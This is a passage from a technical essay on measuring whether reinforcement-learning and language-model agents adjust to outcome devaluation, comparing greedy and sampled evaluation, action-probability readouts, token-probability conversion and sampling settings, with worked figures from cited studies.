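Greedy evaluation shows only whether devaluation changed the agent's highest-valued action. The partly adjusted agent still values KEY at 0.3, but it always takes COIN, so the experimenter would record complete sensitivity to devaluation. With sampling, the agent still chooses KEY 24% of the time. When KEY's value is close to COIN's, greedy evaluation exaggerates the effect of devaluation. A fall in KEY's value from 0.51 to 0.49 switches every greedy choice from KEY to COIN, but lowers the sampled KEY rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

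Greedy evaluation is unaffected by changes in how randomly the agent acts. A fall in β from 5 to 1 can make an unadjusted agent look sensitive to devaluation when its actions are sampled, but its greedy KEY rate stays at 100%. A fully adjusted agent never takes KEY under greedy evaluation at either β.

Greedy testing therefore gives stronger evidence when the agent keeps taking KEY than when it stops. If a softmax agent still takes KEY every time after devaluation, it values KEY at least as much as the coin. If it stops, the value it still assigns to KEY could be anywhere from 0 up to the value of the coin.

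Even when an agent keeps choosing the same action under greedy evaluation, the result can be misleading if something other than value shapes the policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent whose reference policy favoured KEY still takes KEY 66% of the time after full adjustment, so it would take KEY every time under greedy evaluation.

### Ties

If the coin becomes worthless along with the chest, a fully adjusted agent values all four actions at 0. Many programs break such a tie by taking the first action with the highest value, so the greedy KEY rate is 100% if KEY comes first in the list of actions and 0% otherwise. Sampling gives 25% in both cases, as does breaking the tie at random.

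Fixed tie-breaking rules are common. Ayoub and colleagues assume one in their analysis of greedy language models. The planning program in Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, takes the first of the tied actions it encounters. Such a rule does little harm when the only question is whether the agent reaches its goal, but it can decide the result of a devaluation test.

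Exact ties are most likely in agents that store their values in a table and start them all at 0. Neural networks seldom produce two identical outputs, but a trivial difference has the same effect. If a network assigns KEY a value of 0.001 and every other action a value of 0, greedy evaluation gives a KEY rate of 100%, while sampling at a β of 5 gives 25.1%. Repeating the test with the actions in a different order reveals an exact tie. To detect a near-tie, the experimenter has to check the gap between the top two values.

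### Eight games under both rules

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two rules. ProcGen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels. For each of eight games, Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels, using two network designs and three random seeds per design, for a total of 48 networks. After 8 million training steps, each network played 384 episodes under each rule on levels it had not trained on.

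Keshari also measured a random floor, the average score of a policy that picks uniformly among the 15 actions. The random policy played the same sets of levels under the same evaluation program. Scores can be compared only within a game.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
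| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the sampled policies scored five times the floor, and the greedy versions of the same networks scored about half the floor. This happened in all six miner networks. Sampling also did better in coinrun and heist. Greedy choice did better in all six fruitbot networks and five of the six bossfight networks. In the other three games, the differences were within noise. So no single correction could convert scores under one rule into scores under the other.

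In heist, the sampled policies did no better than random play on new levels, and the greedy ones did much worse. An agent earns 10 for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so the average scores correspond to finishing about 29% of levels with sampling, 5% with greedy choice and 32% with random play. Comparing only the sampled and greedy scores would hide the fact that neither beat random play.

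Keshari trained additional heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. On their training levels, these agents scored 6.94 when they sampled actions from the policy and 3.55 when they always took the most probable action, barely above the floor of 3.54. An experimenter who tested only the most probable action would have concluded that the agents had learned nothing.

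Keshari trained the agents in the main comparison on a small budget, so they were weak by the standards of the field. The two rules should agree more closely for a policy that strongly prefers one action in every state. Starpilot's policy had the lowest entropy of the eight games, and its two scores were close. But this compares different games, and Keshari notes that a proper test would vary the entropy within one game. A uniformly random policy is also a weak baseline. A stricter baseline would be the best single repeated action or an agent trained without seeing the screen.

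### Actions with the same effect

The miner policies had an average entropy of 2.09, which is 77% of the maximum for 15 actions (ln 15, or 2.71). They still scored far above the floor, so their play was less random than the entropy suggests. This is partly because many ProcGen actions do the same thing.

To find these duplicates, Keshari collected 400 states per game, copied each one and tried every action from it. Keshari counted two actions as equivalent if, over that step and the four idle steps after it, they produced the same images and rewards and ended the episode at the same point. The games had between 4 and 11 distinct actions. In miner, for instance, three actions all moved the player left. Across the eight games, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from probability spread over equivalent actions.

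Such duplicates could also make greedy evaluation misleading. Suppose three actions at the junction pick up the key and the policy gives each of them 20%, with 30% for COIN and 5% for each idle action. The agent picks up the key 60% of the time when its actions are sampled, but greedy evaluation always chooses COIN because it is the most probable single action. A language model can have the same problem if it has several ways of saying it will pick up the key and only one of saying it will take the coin.

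Keshari tested a merged rule that adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions, finds the group with the largest total and takes the most probable action in that group. This changed the chosen group on 38% of steps in miner, 61% in coinrun and 73% in heist. But the scores in those games fell slightly further, to 0.47, 2.71 and 0.08. Duplicate actions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason greedy choice did so badly.

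Keshari considers it more plausible that a greedy agent can keep repeating a sequence of actions that fails, while random choice would eventually reach the goal. When several actions have similar probabilities, the top one may lead by a small and arbitrary margin, but a greedy agent takes it every time. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism. The merged rule is also an imperfect check, because it lowered the starpilot score from 17.89 to 14.70. Keshari takes this drop as a sign that the rule may have merged some actions that differ in the states a trained agent visits.

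Merging creates a separate problem for devaluation tests, because a group's total probability depends on how many actions it contains as well as on their values. Suppose a softmax agent with a β of 5 values each of three key actions at 0.3, COIN at 0.5 and two idle actions at 0. The key actions have a total probability of 49%, and COIN has 44%. The merged rule therefore picks up the key every time, although the agent values the coin more. Merging is suitable for measuring how often an agent gets the key, but not for measuring which outcome it values most.

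### From game scores to devaluation tests

Keshari measured game scores and did not devalue any outcome, so these results can't show how much residual responding either rule would leave. The direction of the effect differed between games, so it would not carry over to devaluation tests either. But the results show that a network can behave very differently under the two rules, which affects any measure that depends on its behaviour.

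Differences between conditions also depend on the action-selection rule. Keshari mainly studied the generalization gap, the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. In heist, the gap was 1.54 under sampling and 0.71 under greedy choice, but both greedy scores were below the floor. A devaluation effect is also a difference between conditions, so the experimenter should use the same rule in both phases and report it.

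A greedy agent's failures could also be mistaken for sensitivity to devaluation. If the agent gets stuck in a corner before it reaches the junction, it never takes KEY, and an experimenter who counts only key pickups might conclude that it has adjusted completely. The experimenter can detect this by also recording how often the agent reaches the junction and how often it takes the coin.

The random floor for a devaluation test is the rate at which a uniformly random policy takes the devalued action. It is 25% at the junction, or 50% if three of six actions pick up the key. In a full maze, the experimenter has to measure it by running the random policy. An agent can have a KEY rate close to the floor without choosing at random. The partly adjusted agent takes KEY 24% of the time but takes COIN 65% of the time.

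Keshari also checked the code behind twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven evaluated agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions for agents that learn a policy directly. In nine, the line of code that ran the evaluation did not specify whether to sample or take the most probable action. Three of these relied on a default setting. The other six took their test scores from episodes that ran alongside training, so the scores averaged over several versions of the policy. In a devaluation test, such averaging could mix choices from before and after the agent adjusted. Keshari advises checking the code itself, because an evaluation labeled deterministic can still sample at every step.

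The choice of levels can also affect the result. Unless the user sets a seed, ProcGen selects a different subset of levels for each evaluation. Keshari compared the two network designs on three selections of new heist levels, using the same networks each time, and the p-value for the difference in sampled scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. An experimenter should therefore use the same mazes before and after devaluation.

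### Loops and hidden states

A greedy agent can get stuck even if its values are nearly right. If the maze is deterministic and the agent's choice depends only on its current square, an agent that returns to a square will repeat the same loop forever. An agent that samples from its policy can escape. If it has a 10% chance of leaving the loop on each pass, it has a 65% chance of being out within ten passes.

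Ståhlberg and colleagues measured how much such loops reduce the number of problems solved. They trained neural networks to estimate the distance to the goal in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and had the program always move to the state with the lowest estimate. It solved 209 of 269 test problems. When the program also recorded the states it had visited and chose the best unvisited one, it solved 243. In one group of 28 delivery problems, the number solved rose from 0 to 17.

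They note that random choice also helps an agent avoid cycles, but they preferred a deterministic rule because noise makes the results less clear. In a devaluation test, however, a rule that keeps a record of visited states may force an agent onto the key's square once it has visited the other neighbouring squares, even if the agent assigns the key no value.

In other cases the best policy is random. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the example of a short corridor with three squares and a goal at the right end. The agent starts on the left and can move left or right, but the two actions are reversed on the middle square. The agent cannot tell the squares apart, so it has to use the same action probabilities on all of them.

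If it always chooses right, it moves to the middle square, goes back to the start and repeats this forever. If it always chooses left, it stays against the left-hand wall. Let p be the probability of choosing right, and let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the expected numbers of steps to the goal from the three squares:

E₁ = 1 + pE₂ + (1 − p)E₁

E₂ = 1 + pE₁ + (1 − p)E₃

E₃ = 1 + (1 − p)E₂

Solving these equations for the starting square gives

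E₁ = 2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

The average number of steps is lowest, at 11.7, when p is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Greedy evaluation of this optimal policy always chooses right, so the agent never reaches the goal. With an epsilon of 0.1, an epsilon-greedy agent needs about 44 steps on average if it prefers right and about 82 if it prefers left.

If the key lay at the end of this corridor, greedy evaluation would give a KEY rate of 0% before and after devaluation. As with the SARSA agent that avoided the pit, the rate after devaluation would not show whether the agent had adjusted.

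Random choice is optimal here only because the squares look alike. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the agent sees the full state, has a deterministic optimal policy. An agent that remembered its last few moves could work out where it was in the corridor and would not need to randomise. Greedy evaluation is therefore riskier for agents that see only part of a maze and have no memory.

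### Testing the agent that people will use

The best argument for greedy evaluation is that many agents will act greedily once deployed. Ayoub and colleagues describe training a softmax policy and then deploying its greedy version as common in both deep reinforcement learning and the later training of language models. If a delivery robot will always take its most probable action, a key it would pick up only if its actions were sampled does not matter in practice.

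Engineers also have reasons to remove the randomness. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) explain that random controllers typically don't meet the reliability, safety and traceability requirements of industrial plants and self-driving cars. They analyse what happens when designers train an agent with noise and then switch the noise off.

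Their main case is an agent that adds random noise to a continuous action, such as a steering angle, at every step. Let J_A be the expected return with the noise and J_D the return without it. For any setting of the agent's parameters,

|J_D − J_A| ≤ L√d σ

Here σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of dimensions in the action, and L limits how strongly the return can depend on the actions. Suppose that turning the wheel by one extra degree at every step changes the return by at most 0.02. Then switching off noise of 10 degrees changes the return by at most 0.2.

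The parameters that are best with the noise may not be the best without it. Montenegro and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most twice the previous bound, or 0.4 in the example. They also construct a case where the loss is at least 0.28L√d σ, so no general bound could be much tighter.

Training with less noise would narrow the gap but slow learning. In one analysis, halving the noise multiplies the bound on the training data needed by 16, or by 4 if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the actions.

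These guarantees do not cover the junction. A steering angle can change by a fraction of a degree, but there is no action between KEY and COIN, so switching from sampling to greedy choice can change the agent's behaviour completely. A bound on the return would not be enough either, because picking up a worthless key may not lower the return, and two policies with the same return could therefore have very different KEY rates.

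Montenegro and colleagues also study adding noise to the agent's parameters once, at the start of each episode. The agent then follows one deterministic policy until the episode ends. In a devaluation test, it might take KEY on all 20 visits to the junction in one episode and on none in the next. The experimenter should therefore treat the episode, not the individual choice, as the unit when estimating how much the KEY rate varies.

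The main argument for sampling is that it tests the policy that training produced. Training adjusts the action probabilities so that the agent does well when it samples from them. The greedy version is a different policy and may never have been tried. Keshari makes this argument but does not recommend sampling in every case. Greedy evaluation is reasonable when the deterministic policy is itself of interest, or as a second result alongside the sampled one.

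The argument also depends on the algorithm. Keshari regards the greedy action as the trained policy of an agent that learns action values, as in Q-learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some continuous-control agents learn a single action for each state, so they have no learned probabilities to sample from.

An experimenter can run both rules on identical copies of an agent, since switching rules requires no further training. If the greedy KEY rate is 0% and the sampled rate is 24%, a user who deploys the agent with the greedy rule can expect it to leave keys alone at this junction, but the agent may still assign keys some value.

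### What Atari researchers learned

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews the standard software for experiments with agents trained on Atari games, and reports that epsilon-greedy policies tended to score better than greedy ones. Almost every game was fully deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome.

If the game, the starting position and the agent are all deterministic, every episode of a greedy test is the same, and running 100 episodes gives the experimenter no more information than running one. A greedy devaluation test therefore needs some other source of variation, such as different mazes or starting squares.

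An agent can also score well in a deterministic game by memorising actions. Machado and colleagues describe a program called the Brute, which mostly replays the best sequence of actions it has found so far. In an earlier study, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. To discourage memorisation, Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the software. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action with some probability and repeats the previous one. When this probability was 0.25, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

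Sticky actions put the randomness in the game, so episodes can vary even when the agent chooses greedily. They can also free an agent that is stuck in a loop. But an agent that walks towards the key and chooses to turn away at the last moment may repeat its previous step and pick the key up by accident. As with epsilon, the experimenter could use a reference agent that assigns keys no value to measure how often this happens.

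Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017), in *Learning to Repeat*, compared the two methods more directly. Their Atari agents chose both an action and how many steps to repeat it for, from 1 to 30. In the usual test, the agents took the most probable option 90% of the time and sampled from the policy the other 10%. They did not always take the most probable option because the researchers thought a deterministic policy was unsuitable for evaluation. When the researchers increased the share of sampling in stages up to 100%, scores in most games did not fall much. They attribute the larger losses to policies that spread their probability widely. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in ProcGen.

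The agents' behaviour changed more consistently than their scores. Under full sampling, they repeated actions for longer on average in 32 of 33 games. In Kangaroo, the average rose from 7.8 steps to 15.1. A devaluation test counts particular actions, so an agent's KEY rates may differ between the two rules even if it scores equally well under both.

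## Reporting action probabilities in place of choices

An agent's program computes a probability or a value for each action before drawing one. An experimenter who records these numbers doesn't have to estimate the KEY rate from a count of choices, and can detect changes too small to affect the count. But the numbers describe only the states where the experimenter records them, and some leading commercial language models do not return them.

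### Reading the policy at fixed test states

The experimenter picks the test states, such as the junction approached from several directions, and saves the exact input the agent receives in each. The experimenter feeds these inputs to the agent before and after devaluation, each time recording its output and stopping before the program draws an action. If a visible signal such as a red chest marks the devaluation, that signal should be the only difference between the two sets of inputs. An agent with memory also needs the same recorded history both times, because its output depends on past inputs.

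For a softmax agent with a β of 5, the readouts at the junction are:

| Agent | KEY probability | Log-odds of KEY against all other actions | Value of KEY minus best other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 0.913 | 2.35 | 0.5 |
| Partly adjusted, after | 0.240 | −1.15 | −0.2 |
| Fully adjusted, after | 0.066 | −2.65 | −0.5 |

The log-odds fall by 3.5 in the partly adjusted agent and by 5 in the fully adjusted agent, the same amounts as for KEY against COIN alone.

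*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) reports the probability of each action at the first step of an episode, averaged over ten agents that plan towards a preset goal. The plots for individual agents showed mistakes in action selection, so in a devaluation test the experimenter should also show each network's probabilities alongside the average.

### Action values and continuous actions

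Action probabilities add little for an epsilon-greedy agent, because KEY's probability at the junction is either 0.925 or 0.025. The experimenter should instead report the action values and the gap between KEY's value and that of the best other action, as in the last column of the table. The gap distinguishes the partly adjusted agent from the fully adjusted one, although the two make the same choices.

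*Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) uses a similar gap for a network that moves a cursor to a goal. At each of three fixed decision points, the gap is the highest value among the moves that bring the cursor closer to the goal minus the highest value among all other moves. Because only the highest value in each group is used, the size of the group doesn't affect the gap, so three key actions valued at 0.3 each still give a gap of −0.2 against a coin valued at 0.5.

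For continuous actions, the experimenter should report the mean and the spread. Suppose any heading more than 20 degrees to the left takes the agent to the key. Before devaluation, its heading averages 30 degrees left with a standard deviation of 10, so it goes to the key 84% of the time. If devaluation moves the mean to straight ahead, the rate drops to 2.3%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows to 30, the rate drops to 63%, although the agent's average heading still leads to the key. The rate alone would not show whether the mean or the spread had changed.

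### How much noise a readout removes

Let p be the probability of KEY for a particular network in a particular state, and count each choice as 1 for KEY and 0 for anything else. The law of total variance divides the variance of a choice into two parts:

Var(choice) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

The first part comes from differences between networks and between states, and the second from the random draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this law to tests of language models and points out that reading the probabilities eliminates the second part, though the first remains.

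For networks whose KEY probabilities at one junction average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.20. With ten networks, the standard error of the average KEY rate is:

| Data from each network | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 choice | 0.155 |
| 10 choices | 0.077 |
| 100 choices | 0.065 |
| Probability read directly | 0.063 |

Reading the probability removes five-sixths of the variance of a single choice, but it is only slightly more precise than averaging 100 choices per network. The experimenter needs more networks to get below 0.063, and also more test states to generalise to other junctions. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, reading the probabilities cuts the variance by two-thirds, while asking each question six times and averaging cuts it by five-ninths.

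Subtracting the "before" probability from the "after" probability in the same state removes some of the remaining variation. If the two have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives a reduction of one-third for this case, but his formula gives one-half.)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models question by question. Sampling the answers usually added more noise than sampling the questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison of single answers to be significant. With paired questions and averaged answers, 2 to 4 points were enough. The balance between the two kinds of noise may be different in devaluation tests, and a pilot study could measure it.

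Lowering the temperature also removes the noise from drawing actions at random, but Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself of interest. If KEY probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across networks, their variance is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, each network takes KEY either always or never, and the variance triples to 1/4. The average probability can also shift, rising from 67% to 75% if the probabilities are originally spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

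### Changes too small to see in choices

Suppose an agent takes KEY with a probability of 0.9999 before devaluation and 0.99 afterwards. The log-odds of KEY against all other actions fall from 9.2 to 4.6. This drop is nearly as large as full adjustment would produce at a β of 5, yet the agent still has a 37% chance of taking KEY in all of its first 100 choices after devaluation. An experimenter would need roughly 800 choices in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

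A softmax agent with a β of 20 comes close to these figures at the junction. If KEY's value falls from 1 to 0.77, the agent's KEY rate falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9955.

Whether such a small change in behaviour matters depends on how often the agent faces the decision. On a single trip through the maze, the agent almost certainly takes the worthless key either way. Over a million decisions, it leaves the key about 10,000 times instead of 100.

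Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study small probabilities because a model in public use may answer billions of queries. If query i produces an unwanted behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An agent that takes an action with probability 0.0001 at each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. If a devalued action is harmful as well as worthless, a fall in its probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 matters a great deal, even though a short test would probably miss it. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used tests on 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

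When an action's probability is near 0 or 1, a large shift in its log-odds is weaker evidence of sensitivity to devaluation than it appears. Raising KEY's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 gains the junction agent only about 0.005 in reward per decision, so training does little to hold the log-odds at any particular level in this range, and they may drift for reasons unrelated to the chest. Putting an identical copy of the agent through the same phase without the devaluation would show how much they drift. Reporting the change in probability as well keeps readers from mistaking a large shift in log-odds for a large change in behaviour.

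### From single states to whole episodes

The probability that an agent gets the key during an episode depends on how often it reaches the junction as well as on what it does there. Suppose that after devaluation the agent still takes KEY with a probability of 0.9 at the junction, but at an earlier fork it now chooses the path to the junction in only 5% of episodes. It then gets the key in 4.5% of episodes. Reporting only the probability at the junction would suggest that the agent had barely adjusted, although it has adjusted at the fork.

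In a small maze with known rules, the experimenter can calculate the episode rate exactly. Let h(s) be the chance of ever getting the key from state s. Then

h(s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) h(s′)

where P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all actions and next states. Getting the key counts as 1, and ending the episode without it counts as 0. Solving these equations together gives the answer for every starting point. In a larger maze, the experimenter has to run episodes and count, which brings back the noise of the draw.

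Experimenters can in principle reuse episodes recorded before devaluation. The probability of an episode is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that the environment's part cancels when the episode's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under another. The experimenter can therefore weight each old episode by the new policy's action probabilities divided by the old policy's. However, these weights grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

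For example, suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at every step, and the new policy reverses them. Then 1,000 episodes recorded under the old policy are worth about 46 from the new one if each episode has 20 steps, and less than one if each has 50.

Liu and colleagues instead train a model of the environment on recorded episodes and let the agent act in it. They designed this for language-model agents, because running such agents in real environments is expensive and can have irreversible effects. Errors in the simulated environment can still carry over from one step to the next. For an agent in a simple maze, running new episodes is easier.

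### What the numbers mean

A KEY probability of 0.9 means that the agent chooses KEY 90% of the time, not that it is 90% sure KEY is the best action. Training adjusts a policy's probabilities to increase its objective, and an entropy bonus or a penalty for leaving a reference policy can change them even if the outcomes' values stay the same. Action values are also only estimates. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity* describes its value gap as an operational index, used because it matches how the policy selects actions.

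Even a precise readout does not show which mechanism produced a change. Carvalho and colleagues note that an agent with a successor representation would also pass the usual devaluation test. This agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state and, separately, how much reward each state brings. Setting the chest's reward to 0 therefore lowers KEY's value immediately, without forward search.

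### From token probabilities to action probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the experimenter has to convert these into probabilities of actions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) does this for yes-or-no questions. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", discards all other tokens and rescales the two totals so they sum to 1.

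Rescaling the action probabilities to sum to 1 can hide an effect of devaluation. Suppose a model's first token means KEY with probability 0.72, COIN with probability 0.18, and some other reply with probability 0.10. After devaluation, the model mostly asks whether the chest still works, and the probabilities become 0.16, 0.04 and 0.80. KEY's rescaled share is 80% both times, so the experimenter should also report the probability of other replies.

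Many interfaces return only the most probable tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens, flags cases where the total is below 0.90, and excludes them from analyses that need the full distribution. In a devaluation test, this exclusion could discard the states where the agent had adjusted, if adjusting made its replies more varied.

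Some actions take several tokens to name. If a model writes "23" as "2" followed by "3", *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" given "2". It counts "2" as a complete answer only if the model would stop there. *JET* (2026) scores the whole text of each candidate answer token by token, using the model's full vocabulary. Scoring the whole text is necessary for actions such as "pick up key" and "pick up coin", which begin with the same words. Longer wordings tend to have lower probabilities because their probabilities are products of more terms, so a fair comparison uses wordings of similar length or adds up the probabilities of many wordings of each action.

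Jones and colleagues compare three measures that illustrate the trade-off. The probability of one exact output takes little computation but may be far from the probability of the behaviour. The probability of a keyword, given the words before it, takes equally little computation and is usually higher, but it applies only if the model has already written those words. Sampling many complete outputs and checking each one comes closest to measuring the behaviour but takes the most computation.

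The choice of which token's probabilities to read also matters. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes that the first token's probabilities may not match a model's open-ended answer, because that answer might begin with "My answer is". One remedy is to start the answer with a fixed opening and read the probabilities after it.

A language-model agent's test state also includes the transcript so far. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two models pick one of ten options and put the pick into the transcript. When later asked about it, the models favoured that option in about 99% of cases. They were recalling a choice rather than making a new one, so earlier KEY choices in a transcript may have a weaker effect at the next junction. A transcript full of KEY choices could still raise the KEY probability by itself, so the experimenter should use the same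 transcript before and after devaluation.

### Reasoning before the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The action probability is then an average over every reasoning text z that the model might write:

P(KEY) = Σ P(z) P(KEY | z)

The experimenter has to sample reasoning texts because there are too many possible ones to list. Miller recommends repeated sampling for tests that involve reasoning. Recording the final action's probability after each text, instead of sampling one choice, barely reduces the standard error if the reasoning has already made one action nearly certain. For example, suppose the probability of KEY is 0.99 after 12 of 20 sampled texts and 0.01 after the other 8. The average is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.107, while sampling one choice after each text would give a standard error of 0.110.

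In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before the point where he measured the probability, so the measurement partly reflected the model's consistency with an answer it had already given. He cut each text just before the first sentence that committed to an answer and measured again, and the difference between his experimental conditions remained. In a devaluation test, cutting the reasoning this way would give the probability of taking KEY if the model had to act before it finished reasoning, which may differ from the rate at which it takes KEY in normal use.

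### Temperature and truncation

Sampling settings such as temperature change the probabilities after the model has computed them. Another setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest.

Suppose a model gives KEY a probability of 0.04 and COIN 0.96 after devaluation. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds between them, which lowers KEY to 0.0017. A top-p of 0.95 removes KEY entirely, so the model's choices look the same as those of a model that gives KEY a probability of one in a million. A report should state whether it gives the model's unprocessed probabilities or the processed ones, which describe the agent that people will use.

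Shkolnikov measured how often truncation matters. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a factual record, such as an equipment log, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Before sampling an answer, he recorded the models' preference between the true and false answers. After truncation, the sampler could still pick the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. In the other cases, none were false, whatever probability the model had given the false answer before truncation.

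He concludes that whether a model gives a false answer does not show whether it preferred that answer. The same applies to KEY choices after devaluation. However, he treats the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Like greedy evaluation, this ranking alone would miss a partial loss of value.

### Comparing readouts with sampled answers

Studies disagree about how closely the probabilities a model assigns match what it writes, partly because they measure different things. The match is usually close when the answer is a single token in a fixed format. *MORABLES* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about fables, scoring either the token the model produced or the option with the highest probability. The confidence intervals for accuracy under the two methods overlapped. The comparison used three runs on 100 questions, so it could have missed a modest difference.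 Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the two methods gave the same answer to each question.

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) compared token probabilities with how often ChatGPT gave each score to academic articles, and found fairly small discrepancies for the most common patterns. But the probabilities sometimes changed between runs of the same query. In one case, a three-star score had a probability of 90% in one run and 82% in another, with the rest going to four stars. That is a change of 0.7 in log-odds. At a β of 5, an experimenter could mistake it for a loss of 0.14 in KEY's value, so even probabilities read directly from a company's interface need to be measured more than once.

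The match is much worse for free text. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models used the right pronouns for people. One method inserted each pronoun into a prepared sentence and found which version the model gave the highest probability. The other let the model continue the text and checked the first pronoun it wrote. The two methods conflicted in 20.2% of cases. On one dataset, the correlation between them was below 0.18 for every combination of model and pronoun where it could be calculated.

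They suggest that models may be unlikely to write anything like the prepared sentences. Sampling probably also explains some of the conflicts, because they compared the most probable pronoun with a single sampled text. A devaluation test should therefore measure the probabilities in the format the agent uses to act, and check them against a sample of its actions.

### What current interfaces allow

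With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the experimenter can see every token's probability and fully control sampling. Shkolnikov chose his two models for this reason. Access varies among commercial models. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing models' outputs, lists OpenAI models and Google's Gemini from version 2.0 onwards as providing token probabilities.

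Newer reasoning models are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token probabilities unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An experimenter could therefore read probabilities from the first three, but only for a version of the agent that acts without reasoning. OpenAI has a separate migration guide for the more recent GPT-6.2 models.

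Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the k most probable tokens. Reasoning is always on, and the interface rejects requests that supply the start of the model's answer or force the model to use a tool. An experimenter therefore cannot make the model name its action immediately after a fixed opening.

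Some services ignore sampling settings without returning an error. According to OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, temperature, top-p and top-k no longer have an effect from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. An experimenter who set the temperature to 0 would still get random samples and might mistake the variation for a property of the agent.

When an interface returns only text, the experimenter can estimate probabilities by sending the same input many times. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) did this with up to 16 samples per input and found that the estimates ranked texts in much the same order as the true probabilities. Ranking is easier than measuring a small probability. If a model takes KEY 1% of the time, 16 samples will contain no KEY choice in 85% of tests, and the experimenter needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing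 at least one.

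## Separating random responding from retained value

An agent that takes KEY 24% of the time after devaluation may still value keys, or it may assign them no value and choose almost at random. An experimenter can't tell which from the percentage alone, because noise and retained value can both raise it. They can try to separate the two by comparing KEY with actions that never earned a reward, making the agent less random at test, or fitting a model to all its choices, but none of these methods works for every agent.

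### Comparing KEY with the idle actions

A softmax agent takes an idle action only because its choices are noisy. If KEY has lost all its value, the agent takes KEY only because of noise too, so it takes KEY as often as each idle action, whatever its β. If the agent still assigns KEY a value of v, it takes KEY exp(βv) times as often as each idle action. For the partly adjusted agent with a β of 5, this ratio is exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

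This comparison needs far less data than comparing KEY rates alone, which can take thousands of decisions. If the experimenter excludes the COIN choices, a fully adjusted agent picks KEY in one third of the remaining choices at any β, while the partly adjusted agent picks it in 69%. About 60 decisions from the partly adjusted agent give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finding v from the ratio requires a scale, which COIN can provide. The log-odds of choosing KEY over an idle action are 1.5, and those of choosing COIN over it are 2.5, so KEY is worth 60% as much as COIN for any β.

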